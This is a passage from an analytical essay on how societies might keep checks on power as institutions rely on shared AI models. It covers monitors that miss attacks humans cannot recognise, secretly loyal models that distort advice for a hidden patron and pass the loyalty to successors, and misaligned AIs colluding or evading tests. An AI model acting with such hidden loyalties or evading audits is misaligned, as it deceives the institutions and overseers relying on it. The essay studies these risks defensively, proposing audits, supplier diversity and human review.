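The other reason, which holds even if the AIs never cooperate, is that people may become unable to tell whether a plot exists. Suppose a developer trains an AI monitor by rewarding it for warnings that human reviewers confirm. The monitor learns to report attacks that people can recognise. If another AI then finds an attack that looks harmless to people even after careful inspection, the monitor's training gives it no incentive to report the attack, because reviewers wouldn't confirm the warning. Finnveden adds that a developer could train an AI either to announce a conspiracy or to deny one, and that people might have no evidence for deciding which to believe.

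The usual reply, which Roko also gave, is that advisers build track records and that people can eventually check most claims with some effort. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes an earlier form of this hope, using the example of an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a company. If the candidates criticise one another, the child may need to verify only some basic facts to find the best one.

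People can test some disagreements about the distant future early. If two advisers agree about next month but not about five years from now, their predictions must diverge somewhere in between. An official could ask both about the halfway point, then keep halving the interval. About six questions would narrow the 60 months to the month when this happens, and the official could wait until then to see who was right.

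Comparing advisers' predictions with outcomes works well for interest rates or the cost of a bridge. It works less well if the predictions differ only about what happens after an irreversible decision. A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty than of ability, since an adviser could be truthful for years about things that do not affect its goals and lie once about something that does. The strongest model in O'Neill's bargaining game combined reliability and deception in much the same way. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the record an official relies on may be an earlier model's.

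### Weakening without a plot

Checks could also fail together even if no AI wants power. Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways people keep the economy, culture and the state working in their interest. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century.

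If AI takes over the work, this need disappears, and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software. AI could also compete with people as artists and even as companions. Politicians might still make the decisions, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

Kulveit and colleagues address the pluralist objection that the three systems would restrain one another. They answer that one system's influence on another can harm people as easily as protect them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

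Using a healthy system to repair a failing one can make the healthy one more fragile. If AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people will depend on the state for their income, and the state will no longer depend on their taxes. If the state also regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more control over the state would help limit that power, but it would also expose the state to whatever is shaping voters' opinions.

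A ministry, a court and a newspaper can each save money by replacing staff with AI. They can all make this choice without a shared plan, and without any model being faulty. There would be no bribe to find and no culprit to dismiss, so the change would be harder to expose than state capture in South Africa, where reporters could publish leaked emails and prosecutors could trace payments.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. To stay in control, an institution has to sense what is happening around it, decide what to do and intervene. If five regulators all got their information from one flawed model, none of them could do its job, even though the model would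 not be in charge of anything.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence, observes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But AI development needs investment, electricity and a working legal system, and a society with failing institutions might no longer supply them. The timing is also uncertain. If only two judges in 112 let AI draft documents or make decisions, the courts at least still depend on people.

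### Secret loyalties

Someone could also exploit shared reliance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes AI systems that seem to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. The paper identifies the leaders of AI companies as the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. Without telling anyone else, a chief executive could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

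Customers would then bring the loyalty into their own institutions. Suppose a court buys a legal research tool, a regulator buys a system for reading company accounts, and a newspaper buys a fact-checking assistant, all built on the same disloyal model. Nearly all the advice would be honest and useful. But when a question involved the hidden patron's interests, the research tool would leave out a precedent, the accounts system would rank a warning as unimportant, and the assistant would flag an accurate story as doubtful.

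Montesinos had to pay each television owner separately, and any of them could have talked. A secret loyalty in a shared AI model would remove both protections, because nobody would have to approach the judges, officials and editors who used it, and they would have nothing to confess.

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on people who seize power, but a misaligned AI that helped to train its successors could use the same route to pass on its own goal instead of an executive's.

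*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from two cruder ways of subverting a model: systematic political bias, which testers can detect fairly easily, and backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. According to the paper, such attacks are unlikely at current levels of capability, but AI could soon become central to weapons, which would make models a more attractive target for hostile states.

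A routine test could easily miss a model's secret loyalty to a patron. If one question in 10,000 touches the patron's interests, an auditor who tries 1,000 random questions has a 90% chance of asking none of the relevant ones. Auditors would do better to guess who the patron might be. They could give the model pairs of cases that differ only in the name of the person or company, and compare the advice. Even this might fail if the model detected that it was being tested.

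### Several suppliers

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating the most influential AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. This would draw attention to the power of a widely used model, which institutions can easily overlook when each sees the model as one of its own tools. But actors can only check each other if they are separate. If voters, officials and companies all take advice from the same model, it helps shape the decisions of the actors that are supposed to check it.

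Davidson and colleagues suggest, more practically, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose the second-best model is a little worse, so that an institution using it notices a capture with probability 0.25 instead of 0.3 when the model has no fault. If two of the five institutions switch to it, and the two models' faults are independent, the chance that anyone notices rises from 0.50 to 0.55. But the two that switched are now worse at their own jobs, so if each institution chooses for itself, all five will probably buy the best model.

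A legislature could require ministries and regulators to use a variety of AI models, but it could not safely require this of newspapers, because a government that chose a newspaper's software would threaten the independence it was trying to protect.

Buying from different companies also does little to guarantee variety, because accurate models make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points to a better guide. It predicts how often two models will fail together from differences in how they seem to generate their answers. A buyer could test candidates on its own kind of work, count the errors each pair shares, and choose a pair that shares few.

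Using models from several suppliers would not help if every model were misaligned and they made a deal with each other, as the two AIs in *AI 2027* do. It therefore protects better against accidents, and against a loyalty planted in one company's models, than against a flaw in how the whole industry trains its models.

### Wider access and closer competition

Davidson and colleagues also want AI companies to share their most advanced systems with several outside parties and to audit those systems for secret loyalties. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Both proposals would let a regulator or a rival use tools as good as the leading company's own to confront it.

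These measures reduce the danger from ambitious people inside an AI company, but they also encourage everyone to use the same model, with the same faults. Wider access is safe only if outsiders can inspect what they are getting. Cotra would also require internal controls, verified by a third party, that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something other than obey the law.

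Government control might not solve this problem. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will then decide what the models aim for and when to release them. Courts and legislatures that used those models would be taking advice from systems controlled by the branch they are supposed to restrain.

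Another way to spread power is to keep several companies equally capable. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and it would leave companies less time for safety work, a problem she warned about. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months investigating a suspicious test result and still be ahead, but a company with a two-week lead would lose its lead by doing so.

More competition could therefore give institutions more models to choose from but make those models less trustworthy. In the example above, giving each of the five institutions a different model raises the chance of noticing a capture from 0.50 to 0.63. But if haste also raised each model's fault rate from 40% to 60%, the chance would drop to 0.47, which is lower than if the institutions had shared one carefully built model.

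Buterin would spread the technology itself as well as access to it. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he feared that governments could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", a data and defence software company, for their physical security. He wanted them to combine locally developed and open-source technology instead.

An institution that runs a model on its own computers has some protection from the supplier, which cannot change the model overnight, switch it off or read the questions that staff ask it. Hugging Face relied on such a model to investigate the July break-in. But if a thousand town councils download the same model, they all get the same errors, and any loyalty that someone trained into it. For the councils to be independent of one another as well as of the supplier, different groups would have to train different models, which costs far more than copying one.

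### Checks without AI

A cheaper way to keep some independence is to leave part of the work to people. An audit office could give a random sample of its cases to staff who work only from original documents and do not consult AI. In 2026 the American courts still had many people used to working without AI, since 43 of the 112 judges in the survey had never used it in their work.

Such people may become scarce. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over, even before it does. A trainee who expects software to read all company accounts within five years has little reason to spend three years learning to read them. An institution that wants to keep a human check will have to pay for the training itself and accept slower work on the cases it samples.

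A small sample could catch widespread interference. Suppose staff re-examine one case in 20 and a corrupted adviser distorts 50 cases a year. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, though the staff would still have to recognise what was wrong with it. If the adviser distorted only one decisive case, the sample would miss it 19 times out of 20. The most important decisions, such as who is appointed to lead a regulator or whether to drop a major prosecution, should therefore always go to such staff.
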